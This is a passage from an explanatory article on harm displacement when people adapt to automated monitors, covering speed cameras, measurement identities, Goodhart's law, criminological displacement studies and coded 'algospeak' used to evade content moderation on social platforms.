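# Harm displacement when people adapt to automated monitoring

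## Recorded incidents and actual harm

An automated monitor is a computer system that observes what people do and flags, blocks or logs whatever it classifies as a violation. Social media companies, game publishers, universities, employers and AI companies all run such systems, which produce counts of posts removed, messages blocked, exams flagged or accounts banned. Harm displacement occurs when monitored people adapt, and harm that the monitor has prevented or made riskier in one form or place reappears in another. The number of recorded violations can then fall much more than the actual harm does.

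Monitors differ mainly in what they observe. A content classifier scores posts, images or videos on a platform and removes or demotes those that seem to break the platform's rules. A chat filter scans messages between users and blocks or masks some of them. Exam proctoring software monitors a candidate's webcam, microphone and screen during a remote test and flags behaviour that looks like cheating. Workplace trackers log data such as keystrokes, location, driving style or time on a task. Misuse detection on an AI service checks users' requests, and often the model's answers, for signs of fraud, hacking or other forbidden uses. Each of these observes only part of what people do and misses some of what happens within that part, and people who work out roughly where the gaps are can exploit them.

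### Five responses to a monitor

The roadside speed camera is an older, familiar kind of automated monitor. It stands at a known spot, measures only speed and identifies offenders by their number plates. Suppose the authorities install one on a road where a driver habitually speeds.

She may stop speeding because she expects a fine. That is deterrence, the response the camera is there to produce.

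A driver may keep speeding past a camera but use a plate that it cannot read. This is disguise, in which someone does the same thing in the same place but alters it so that the monitor fails to recognise it. The UK Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* (2026) lists "ghost plates" among the illegal plates that drivers use to escape speeding, parking and clean-air penalties. Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* gives a parliamentary group's estimate that as many as one vehicle in fifteen may have modified plates. This is an upper estimate that covers several kinds of non-compliant plate, so it does not measure how many people are evading speeding fines.

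A driver may brake for a speed camera and accelerate once past it, which road researchers call the kangaroo effect. This is concealment, because the driver still speeds but does so out of the camera's range. Marciano (2015) cites two studies in which average speed 500 metres after a camera had returned to its level 500 metres before it. In one of them, about 80% of drivers were over the limit by that point.

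A driver may respond to a speed camera by taking a different road and speeding there. This is relocation, which criminologists study when they ask whether policing one place moves crime to another. Or she may keep to the limit and read messages on her phone during the slower journey. This is substitution, in which a harmful act that the camera does not measure replaces the one it does.

Drivers as a group will show some mixture of all five, but speed cameras seem to do more good than harm overall. Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, studied more than 2,500 fixed cameras across Great Britain. Authorities tend to put cameras on the worst roads, so Tang compared sites that had received a camera with sites that would get one a few years later, rather than with camera-free roads. After installation, collisions fell by 17 to 39% and deaths by 58 to 68%. The effect was strongest within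 about 500 metres and faded with distance. Beyond 1.5 kilometres there were signs of a rebound in collisions, injuries and deaths, which Tang calls suggestive. Tang still estimates the net benefit of another 1,000 cameras at around £21 million.

Tang looked at reported collisions, which happen whether or not a camera is present, rather than fines. Drivers in England and Wales received 166,216 fines in 2015, and a fall in that number could reflect any of the five responses.

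### The identity R = H × s × d

Call the number of recorded incidents R: the harmful acts that a monitor detects and counts. Call actual harm H: all harmful acts of the kind in question, counted or not, in every channel, where a channel is any place, platform, tool or type of act through which people can do harm. Two further quantities connect them. Coverage, s, is the share of actual harm that takes place in channels the monitor watches. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the monitor records a harmful act in a watched channel. Then

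R = H × s × d

This identity holds by definition. It excludes false alarms, so the total in a raw log of flags, which also includes harmless acts, can exceed R. The identity helps sort the five responses, all of which lower R, by the term they change. Stopping lowers H. Disguise and concealment lower d without changing H, while relocation and substitution lower s.

The distinction between concealment and relocation is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on how the watched channel is defined. A driver who speeds up after passing a camera is concealing her speed if the channel is the whole road, and d falls. If the channel is only the stretch in front of the lens, she has relocated her speeding, and s falls. The product of s and d is the same under both definitions.

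An invented example shows how far recorded incidents (R) and actual harm (H) can diverge. Before people adapt, they commit 1,000 harmful acts, all in a watched channel (s = 1). The monitor detects 60% of them (d = 0.6), so it records 600.

| Response | Acts before | Acts after | Chance of detection | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 400 | 400 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Disguise | 300 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
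| Relocate out of view | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 100 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | | 270 |

Recorded incidents have fallen by 55%, from 600 to 270, while harm has fallen by 10%. Coverage is now 700 out of 900, or about 0.78, and the average detection probability in the watched channel is 270 out of 700, or about 0.39. Of the 330 fewer records, disguise accounts for 150, relocation for 120 and stopping for 60.

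Suppose instead that nobody disguises or relocates anything and 550 acts stop. The monitor again records 270 acts (0.6 × 450), but the harm is half as great. We therefore cannot tell from a falling rate alone how much harm has fallen.

Public health has a version of this problem. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes infected people who never see a doctor, and so are unknown to the health system, from those who see one but are missing from the official figures. The first gap resembles s and the second resembles d. In the paper's worked example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care are reported. Every 1,000 reported cases therefore represent about 1,800 people who sought care, 3,000 with symptoms and 3,300 infections. Epidemiologists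 call the ratio of the true number to the reported number a multiplication factor.

Such a factor is accurate only while the behaviour behind it stays the same. In the 1,000-act example, the right factor before adaptation is 1,000/600, or about 1.7. An operator who applies it to the later count of 270 will estimate 450 harmful acts when there are 900. Factors change in medicine too. Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger share of cases to be recorded in outbreak years, when media coverage is heavy. But unlike most patients with food poisoning, people who break a platform's rules have a reason to avoid being counted.

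### Ordinary detection error

A monitor with d = 0.6 was already missing 400 of every 1,000 acts before anyone adapted to it. These misses are ordinary detection error, which calls for a different remedy from displacement because better sensors or more training data may reduce it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal way to separate the two. A prediction is performative when it influences the thing it predicts, as when a traffic app reports an empty road and drivers fill it. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Performative prediction replaces that distribution with a function, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If φ denotes the model that was in place before, the average error of the new model once it is deployed is

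Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the new model's error on behaviour before people responded to it. The bracket is the change in error caused by their response, and it is zero if they do not respond. If the error is the share of harmful acts that go unrecorded, it starts at 40% in the 1,000-act example and rises to 70% after adaptation, when 630 of 900 acts go unrecorded. Ordinary error therefore accounts for 40 percentage points and adaptation for 30. A developer who tests a monitor on last year's data measures only the ordinary error.

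Retraining a monitor on fresh data does not necessarily reveal unrecorded harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when it looks optimal on the data that its own deployment produces, and they compare such stable points to echo chambers. Another model might do better, but the incoming data gives no reason to look for it. If a monitor learns only from its own channel, its data also leaves out acts that have moved elsewhere.

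Recorded crime can also change because police change how they record it. The Office for National Statistics reports in its bulletin on crime in England and Wales for the year to June 2026 that police-recorded robbery rose by 10%, to 88,282 offences, mainly because forces had improved their recording of robberies from businesses. Robbery of personal property fell by 7%. Over the same year, police-recorded violence without injury rose by 2%, while the estimate from the national crime survey, which asks members of the public about their experiences, fell by 35%. The two sources cover different populations, so they need not agree exactly. Still, the Office regards police records as better indicators of police activity than of crime trends, even without assuming that offenders adapted.

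### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Counts become even less reliable when people use them as targets. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through a rewording by Keith Hoskin to its popularisation by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, quotes Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is similar and arguably older. It holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

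These sayings cover several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: a measure is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects on the measure selects partly for noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
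- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, break it.

Regressional failure can happen without anyone adapting to the monitoring. The ten platforms with the fewest recorded incidents, for example, will include some that are safe and some whose monitors miss a lot. Displacement is adversarial, and is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, an incentive gives people the goal of changing the regulator's measure on top of the goals they already have, so they look for any way to change it. A driver who faces fines wants to get home quickly and stay off the record, and can do both with an unreadable plate.

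Displacement is therefore one mechanism of Goodhart's law, but each can occur without the other. Drivers brake for cameras even when no official has a target for speeding offences. A count can also stop tracking harm when the monitored people haven't changed their behaviour, for instance if a moderation team judged on incident numbers narrows its definition of an incident.

Whether people stop a monitored behaviour or evade detection depends largely on which is easier. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) models a person with features x who faces a classifier f and picks the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score after the change minus the difficulty of making it. The paper calls a change improvement if it makes the real outcome better, and gaming if it alters only the classifier's output. Stopping is improvement in this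 sense, and disguise is gaming. A crude measure can still produce improvement if the honest change is easier. For example, a driver who passes six cameras on her way to work may find it easier to keep to the limit than to brake six times.

This work has two limits as a guide to displacement. Miller and colleagues judge a classifier by the average change in outcomes. By that test, the monitor in the 1,000-act example encourages improvement because harm falls, even though people disguised three times as many acts as they stopped. Their model also assumes that everyone stays under the classifier, so it cannot represent relocation. Their main theorem still applies, at least in spirit. They prove that designing a classifier that reliably brings about improvement means solving a causal inference problem, because someone has to know which changes in behaviour affect the real outcome. The classifier's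 scores do not provide that information.

### A common unit for different harms

Unlike the other responses, substitution can be measured only if H covers more than one kind of harm. If H includes only speeding, a driver who slows down but picks up her phone is counted as having stopped offending, and her change counts as a success for the camera in the identity. To capture the harm from phone use, H must include it too, and someone has to decide how much phone use is as bad as one act of speeding.

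Some fields have units for measuring harm. Tang values collisions, injuries and deaths in pounds. Gibbons and colleagues use disability-adjusted life years, which combine ill health and early death in a single number so that health agencies can compare diseases.

The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion about whether total harm fell. Suppose that each of the 100 people who stopped in the 1,000-act example took up another harmful act that the monitor does not measure. The monitor records 270 incidents however harmful the new act is, but total harm falls by 5%, to 950 units, if the new act does half as much harm as the old one, and rises by 10%, to 1,100 units, if it does twice as much.

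Even a single kind of harm can need weighting. Deaths near Tang's cameras fell by a much larger proportion than collisions did, so counting crashes alone would understate the cameras' benefit. Pounds and life years are fairly good measures of harm from road accidents and infections. It is harder to say how many insulting messages amount to one case of grooming, or how much undetected cheating equals one unsafe shortcut at work. An estimate of net harm that includes substitution depends on such comparisons.

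## Displacement, deterrence and diffusion of benefits in crime prevention

Criminologists have studied for decades whether offenders move to the next street when police concentrate on one, because this displacement is the standard objection to preventing crime in particular places. In more than a hundred evaluations, researchers have usually found that most of the prevented crime does not reappear nearby. They know much less about offenders who stay where they are and change their methods, which people facing an automated monitor can often do.

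### Types of displacement

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, lists five things offenders may change: the place, time, target, method or type of offence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds a sixth, a change of offender, in which new people take up the crime. Guerette illustrates some of these changes with a project that puts gates on alleys to stop burglars from entering houses at the back. The table extends that example to all six changes and matches each with the closest of the five responses to a monitor.

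| What changes | Example after the gates go up | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The burglar breaks into houses on an ungated street | Relocation |
| Time | He comes at hours when the gates are open | Concealment |
| Target | He breaks into shops instead of houses | Relocation |
| Method | He enters from the front | Disguise or concealment |
| Offence | He robs people in the street | Substitution |
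| Offender | He gives up, and another burglar takes his place | None |

The types of displacement match the five responses only loosely. A new method may count as disguise or concealment, depending on whether the act stays in view. A change of offender has no counterpart because the five responses describe what one person does. Guerette prefers to call a change of offender "replacement" and keeps "displacement" for changes people make in order to continue offending. Replacement still matters for actual harm (H), which may stay the same even after a monitor has stopped everyone it caught.

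A measure can also reduce crime outside the places or types of crime it targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, a project against shop burglary might also reduce shoplifting. Evaluations will understate a measure's effect if they ignore diffusion and overstate it if they ignore displacement.

### The argument that displacement is inevitable

The belief that prevention always displaces crime assumes that offenders' motivation is fixed, that they have other opportunities, and that switching to those opportunities is easy. If any of these assumptions is even partly false, prevention should eliminate some crime rather than displace all of it.

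The idea of fixed motivation comes from theories that trace crime to causes such as unemployment or the values of a subculture. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) explains that many people take these theories to imply that a thwarted offender must look elsewhere, since a locked gate does nothing about the underlying cause. Rational-choice theory holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward when deciding whether to commit a crime. On this view, people commit some crimes only because they are easy. Guerette gives the example of hotel guests who casually take things from their rooms. If the hotel fastens down its alarm clocks, these guests are unlikely to look for another hotel where they can steal one.

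Guerette also describes a street prostitution market in London where the authorities closed roads and increased policing. Researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas. Many had been selling sex because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up when it became harder and riskier. Guerette expects displacement to be more likely, however, among people with addictions, career criminals and those who offend for money than among people who act on impulse or emotion.

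Offenders blocked from one crime have other opportunities, but these may be poor substitutes. When security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles improved in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell, with no sign that offenders moved to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes they thought might replace it. Offenders also can't use an opportunity they don't know about. If police close a shop that sells alcohol to teenagers, its teenage customers may not know of another.

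Switching can also be difficult. An offender may have to learn a new technique, find out where the exits are or compete with people who already work in an area. Criminologists therefore expect displacement to become less likely farther from familiar places, a hypothesis called familiarity decay. Even a determined offender may commit fewer crimes while scouting for new targets. Guerette warns, though, that researchers have done little to test familiarity decay and similar propositions directly.

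The same theory can explain diffusion. Offenders rarely know exactly where or when a measure applies, so they may avoid nearby places that carry no extra risk. They may also decide that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort. Guerette calls the first process deterrence and the second discouragement. Both depend on offenders overestimating how far the measure reaches.

### A study designed to detect displacement

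Most early evidence came from evaluations designed mainly to test whether crime had fallen in the target area. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe what they believe was the first study to make displacement its primary outcome. They worked with police at two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a street prostitution market and the other with drug dealing and violent crime.

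The researchers chose the sites so that displacement would be easy to see. Both markets involved crimes committed for money, which gave offenders a reason to continue. No physical boundary enclosed either site. The surrounding streets had enough crime for a decrease to be visible, but not so much that an increase would be hard to detect.

Police then greatly increased their activity in each target area. At the drug site, for instance, a nine-officer task force moved into an area that had previously had two officers. The researchers marked out two catchment areas around each target, one next to it and one farther out, where police made no extra effort. Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each of a single block for 20 minutes. Their counts did not depend on police records, which can show more crime when more officers are present even if crime is falling.

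In the first month, visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three events per observation to one. Adjusted for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the nearer catchment area and 55% in the farther one. At the other site, observed drug activity in the target area fell by 55% in the first month. The catchment areas there saw adjusted falls of 33 to 80% over the periods compared, but they had so little drug activity to begin with that the falls were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Falls in public disorder, such as drinking and loud disputes, were significant in both catchment areas.

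The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested at the two sites. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six drug arrestees (11.8%) said they had moved their activities. Most offenders lived close to where they worked and felt comfortable there. Dealers also feared violence from established rivals. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said.

Some of the fall in the catchment areas probably happened because police had taken a number of offenders off the streets for long periods, and those people may have been offending in the surrounding blocks too. An automated monitor that only flags or blocks acts cannot reduce harm in this way. But Weisburd and colleagues found that offenders did not know the limits of the operation, so it was reasonable for them to stay away from neighbouring streets.

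The study had no comparison sites, and its adjustment for citywide trends relied on emergency calls. A more serious problem for measuring total harm is that observers on the street could not see indoors. Offenders often changed their methods, for example by arranging meetings with clients in advance to stay off the street, so some of the 70% fall in visible prostitution may have been concealment. Weisburd and colleagues think total crime probably fell anyway, because people who adapt in this way are likely to offend less, but the street counts cannot confirm this.

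### The weighted displacement quotient

Suppose crime falls by 100 in a target area and rises by 20 next door. Whether the 20 represents displacement depends on what would have happened without the intervention. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to compare the two changes. It uses crime counts from a target area (T), a buffer area to which crime might move (B) and a control area that the intervention should not affect (C). With 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period after it,

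WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the buffer area relative to the control area, and the denominator is the change in the target area relative to the control area. If the intervention worked, the denominator is negative, so a positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits and a negative one indicates displacement. At −1, displacement has cancelled the whole gain, and below −1 it has exceeded the gain.

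Guerette applies the method to a policing project that combined enforcement with better lighting and fencing, youth work and other measures in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. The last two columns below apply the control area's trend to the other areas to make the result easier to interpret.

| Area | Before | After | Expected after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 207 | 110 | 214 | 104 |
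| Buffer | 178 | 157 | 184 | 27 |
| Control | 308 | 318 | – | – |

The quotient is

(157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308) = −0.084 / −0.326 ≈ 0.26

For every four crimes prevented in the target area, the project seems to have prevented about one more in the buffer. (Guerette gives 0.411, which is an arithmetic error.) Together, the two areas had about 131 fewer crimes than expected, which is called the total net effect. If crime in the buffer had instead risen to 235, the quotient would have been about −0.49, meaning that displacement would have cancelled about half of the gain and left a net reduction of just over 50 crimes.

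Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to an intervention only if crime has fallen in the target area. This condition matters because the quotient would also be positive, and look like diffusion, if crime rose in both the target and the buffer relative to the control area.

The quotient also does not show how much of a change is due to chance. If crimes occur independently, the estimate of 27 crimes prevented in the Lancashire buffer has a standard error of about 24, so the apparent diffusion could easily be due to chance. The estimate of 104 crimes prevented in the target area is about four times its standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

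If police record half as large a share of crimes in the buffer as in the target, the quotient will be half its true size. A change in coverage or detection in just one of the three areas would also distort it.

### What the reviews found

The largest set of results on displacement comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach makes crime harder, riskier or less rewarding through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement or looked in several places, which produced more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

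| What might change | Observations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Across all observations, diffusion was at least as likely as displacement, as criminologists often say, but only because evaluators examined spatial displacement and diffusion so often. In the 300 observations of other types, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Those types correspond more closely to disguise, concealment and substitution.

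The percentages show how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. An observation counts the same whether displacement cancelled 5% of the gain or all of it. Guerette cautions that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the direct effect. In those, displacement tended to be smaller than the gain, so the interventions still helped on average.

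Reviews of other interventions found similar results. Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 studies of police operations focused on small areas. Crime fell significantly in the target areas, while the average change nearby was not significant but was in the direction of diffusion. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, pooled 20 studies of interventions in larger areas. They also found a significant fall in crime in the target areas, and no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

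Bowers and colleagues point out that a problem may get worse on one side of a target area and better on another, yet most studies report a single figure for the whole surrounding ring. An average near zero could therefore include both increases and decreases in crime. Even so, these reviews should have found widespread and nearly total displacement to neighbouring streets if it existed. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that local prevention generally just moves crime to nearby areas.

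CREST's more recent review, which covers studies published up to March 2021, found displacement more often. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some form of it. Of the 33 that looked for diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. These figures are higher than Guerette and Bowers' partly because CREST counts studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted observations. If a study checked five neighbouring areas and found displacement in one, CREST would count it as a study that found displacement, while the older review would count one observation of displacement out of five.

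CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. However, the two percentages have different denominators, and more studies found displacement than diffusion. Researchers may also have chosen to test for diffusion where they had reason to expect it.

### Displacement that the studies could miss

The main objection to this literature is that researchers have mostly looked where displacement is easiest to measure. Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers' observations concern place, while 9% concern method and 5% concern time. An evaluator can look for spatial displacement by counting the same offence in the next street. A new method is harder to find because police records may not describe how people committed each crime, and the evaluator may not know what to look for.

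Even spatial displacement can escape notice. If 50 burglaries move into a buffer that normally has 100, the increase is obvious, but if they spread across a city that has 5,000, the 1% rise will be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. A narrow buffer, however, misses crime that travels farther. A study that stopped at 500 metres, for example, would have missed Tang's possible rebound in collisions more than 1.5 kilometres from speed cameras. Guerette notes that most evaluations also track crime for less than two years after an intervention, though displacement may emerge gradually.

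Guerette acknowledges that the reviews may undercount displacement because some of it may be undetectable, as when offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up internet fraud. This kind of evidence cannot show how large any undercount is.

The cases of non-spatial displacement in CREST's review are few but varied. After one scheme encouraged residents to mark their property, household burglaries fell and commercial burglaries rose. In two studies, burglars changed their methods in response to measures such as stronger doors. Pirates also changed tactics when ships were guarded more closely at sea.

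Two studies found a change in the type of offence. In one, vehicle theft, robbery, bicycle theft and theft from people increased after the introduction of burglary security devices. This is consistent with substitution, but it does not establish that the same burglars committed the other crimes. CREST cautions that many studies in the field are designed in ways that make it hard to attribute displacement to the intervention.

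The review's one case of offender displacement comes from the port of Rotterdam. After the port tightened its security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by helping organised criminals bypass checks or by supplying information and access cards. Better control of outsiders had made insiders more useful to the traffickers. Evaluators who counted only intrusions by outsiders would have concluded that the tighter security had worked.

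Crime prevention can reduce harm even when offenders switch to a different offence. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm, as when burglars turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more, as when they turn to armed robbery. CREST found that studies seldom compared the harm prevented with the harm displaced.

### What carries over to online settings

The findings about motivation probably apply online. Someone who types an insult in anger may drop it when a filter blocks the message, much as a hotel guest may not steal an alarm clock that is fastened down. A professional fraudster has more reason to keep trying. The effect of monitoring will therefore depend on the mix of casual and committed offenders, so no single displacement rate from criminology will fit every platform.

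Online settings differ most from Jersey City in how easily people can switch. A drug dealer there risked being killed if he moved to another neighbourhood, whereas a user whose account a platform has closed may be able to open another, or join a different service, within minutes. Physical distance is also little obstacle online, so the assumption that people can switch easily, which often fails on the street, is more plausible there.

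Some online moves are still difficult. A seller who runs scams loses an established reputation by switching marketplaces, and a harasser who leaves a game may lose contact with the victim. A student sitting a remote exam usually cannot choose another exam provider. These people have more reason to stay and change their methods, the form of displacement criminologists have studied least.

Diffusion of benefits may also be weaker online. In Jersey City, it depended partly on offenders not knowing where the police operation ended. Users can often test a filter many times at little risk and tell one another what gets through, so they may learn its limits quickly unless the operator adds uncertainty, for instance with random checks.

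The reasoning behind the weighted displacement quotient also applies to automated monitoring, but the buffer is hard to define. Displaced harm may be most likely to move to a rival service, a private group or new wording, and the operator may have no counts from any of them. If the operator uses only its own logs, it will record zero incidents in the buffer both before and after the change. The quotient will then be zero, which would normally indicate no displacement, even if a lot of harm has moved.

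## Coded language under content moderation

Criminologists have seldom studied changes of method, but on social media such changes can leave a written trace. People who expect software to penalise a word may misspell it or replace it with another word or an emoji. Users and researchers call this algospeak. Common examples from TikTok are "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". Some algospeak disguises harmful posts, but a lot of it appears in posts that break no rule.

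### How codes arise and wear out

People usually start using coded words after a platform removes content, or is rumoured to. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most said TikTok had notified them of a rule violation at least once, always for content they considered harmless. Some also believed TikTok had hidden their videos from viewers without telling them, which users call shadowbanning. To avoid both, they copied altered words from other creators or invented their own.

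A code that spreads widely becomes easier to detect. Several of the creators thought TikTok's software had begun to detect the common respellings, so they moved on to less obvious words, emojis or gestures. One complained that TikTok could "still figure out what I'm trying to say". If developers then update the software to detect the new code, users have a reason to replace it again.

When people who post harmful content start using new coded language, the filter is less likely to catch their posts, so recorded incidents fall while actual harm stays the same. Once developers add the new language to the filter, detection and recorded incidents rise again. An operator could easily mistake the drop for an improvement and the later rise for a new wave of abuse.

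The cycle can also run when the platform has done nothing. Three of the creators doubted that TikTok shadowbans anyone, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Someone whose video gets few views cannot easily tell whether software suppressed it or people weren't interested. Klug and colleagues found their participants by searching for algospeak and had only the creators' accounts, so the interviews are good evidence of why people use codes, but not of how many do or how well the codes work.

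Algospeak overlaps with slang, which mainly serves a group of speakers, but it develops in response to software. It can also become slang. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Yates (2024) interviews the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who traces "le dollar bean" to TikTok's text-to-speech feature mispronouncing "le$bean", a coded form of "lesbian". Lesbian users then adopted the phrase to describe themselves. "Unalive" has spread to other platforms, so some people who write it may not be trying to evade moderation.

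Censorship evasion targets a government's restrictions rather than a company's. The two kinds of restriction are hard to separate in China, where platforms enforce state rules alongside their own. A dog whistle hides its meaning from people outside a group, while someone who writes "seggs" for "sex" wants every human reader to understand it. A word can be both a dog whistle and algospeak, for instance when extremists use a term that neither outsiders nor filters recognise.

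### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

An early large study of coded language looked at posts that promote eating disorders as a lifestyle. After critical press coverage in 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several of the tags that people used to find such posts, and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened after these restrictions.

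Users respelled the restricted tags, and the variants became more complex over time. Communities that used the variants had 15 to 30% more participation and support than those that used the original tags. Tags used alongside the variants also expressed more toxicity, self-harm and vulnerability.

We would expect these results even if nobody became more extreme, though they are often read as evidence that moderation made the community stronger and more extreme. The most committed members had the most reason to learn the new tags, while casual ones may have left, leaving a smaller group with higher average engagement. To tell which happened, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the restrictions and count those who left. Blocking a search may also have kept some people from coming across the posts by accident, even if it did little to stop those who were looking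 for them.

Some users later gave up tags altogether. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (Gerrard, 2018) describes users who avoided hashtags and other text clues that would link their posts to eating disorders. A longer list of blocked misspellings would not catch these posts, and researchers who collect posts by tag will miss them too.

More recent work suggests that the content has persisted in less explicit forms. *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026) describes material ranging from open advocacy to indirect triggers, such as posts about how many calories someone eats. Instagram's restrictions cannot fully explain this, because these communities have existed online since the 1990s and moved to visual platforms from older websites and forums (*Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, 2026).

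### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

A much larger count of coded words comes from China. For *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots. These plots contain plenty of killing, drugs and sex, so sensitive words come up often. The narrators usually say a sensitive word aloud while the caption shows an altered version, which makes the change easy to check. Of the 96 channels, 73 also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with far more followers there, so Zhao thinks the creators were mainly responding to Chinese platforms rather than to YouTube.

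Zhao counted only words in which Latin letters indicating the pronunciation replace some or all of the Chinese characters. Zhao used the language model GPT-4o to generate a likely meaning for each altered word, then checked the results by hand. The resulting dictionary has 2,067 altered terms. It leaves out emojis, euphemisms and skipped words, so Zhao's figures are a lower bound for coded language in these videos.

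About 80% of the channels altered words, and about 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word. But creators usually wrote sensitive words normally. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
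| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 1.8% |

Words like "most" and "first" are on the list because Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims about products. The law does not apply to someone who calls a character the first to die. A vice-president of Douyin has said informally that the platform's language restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that many of the supposed bans are just rumours, but creators still alter the words.

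Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms moderate. This fits the evidence, but Zhao did not interview the creators and could not inspect Douyin's software. If Douyin's public description of its moderation is incomplete, some of the creators' caution may be justified.

Creators also don't seem to share one clear list of forbidden words. Zhao ran a 5% sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check their scripts. Between them, the tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered (36%). They also flagged thousands of words that creators had not altered.

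The alteration rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the 498 videos that contained a paid advertisement, after adjustment for caption length and the creator's followers and likes. Zhao had expected creators to be more careful when they had money at stake. Creators altered superlatives more often in these videos, however, at 3.0% compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. They seem to have been more careful with the words that the law and Douyin explicitly warn about. Zhao has no explanation for why they were less careful with other words.

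Because creators often post the same video on several platforms, the strictest platform can influence the wording on all the others. YouTube viewers see captions that creators probably altered with Douyin in mind. Zhao also found hardly any coded terms for the most politically sensitive subjects, and suspects that creators avoid those subjects entirely. Counting altered words doesn't capture this avoidance, which may be the strongest response to moderation.

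### Disguise in videos that may harm teenagers

Retelling a violent film does little harm, so we can learn almost nothing from Zhao's figures about how often people use codes to hide harmful content. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*. They set up accounts posing as teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, another Chinese video platform, and collected the videos the platforms recommended. They classed a video as potentially harmful if it featured or targeted adolescents and carried a foreseeable risk to them. Examples include sexualised images of minors, dangerous stunts and attempts to recruit children into fraud.

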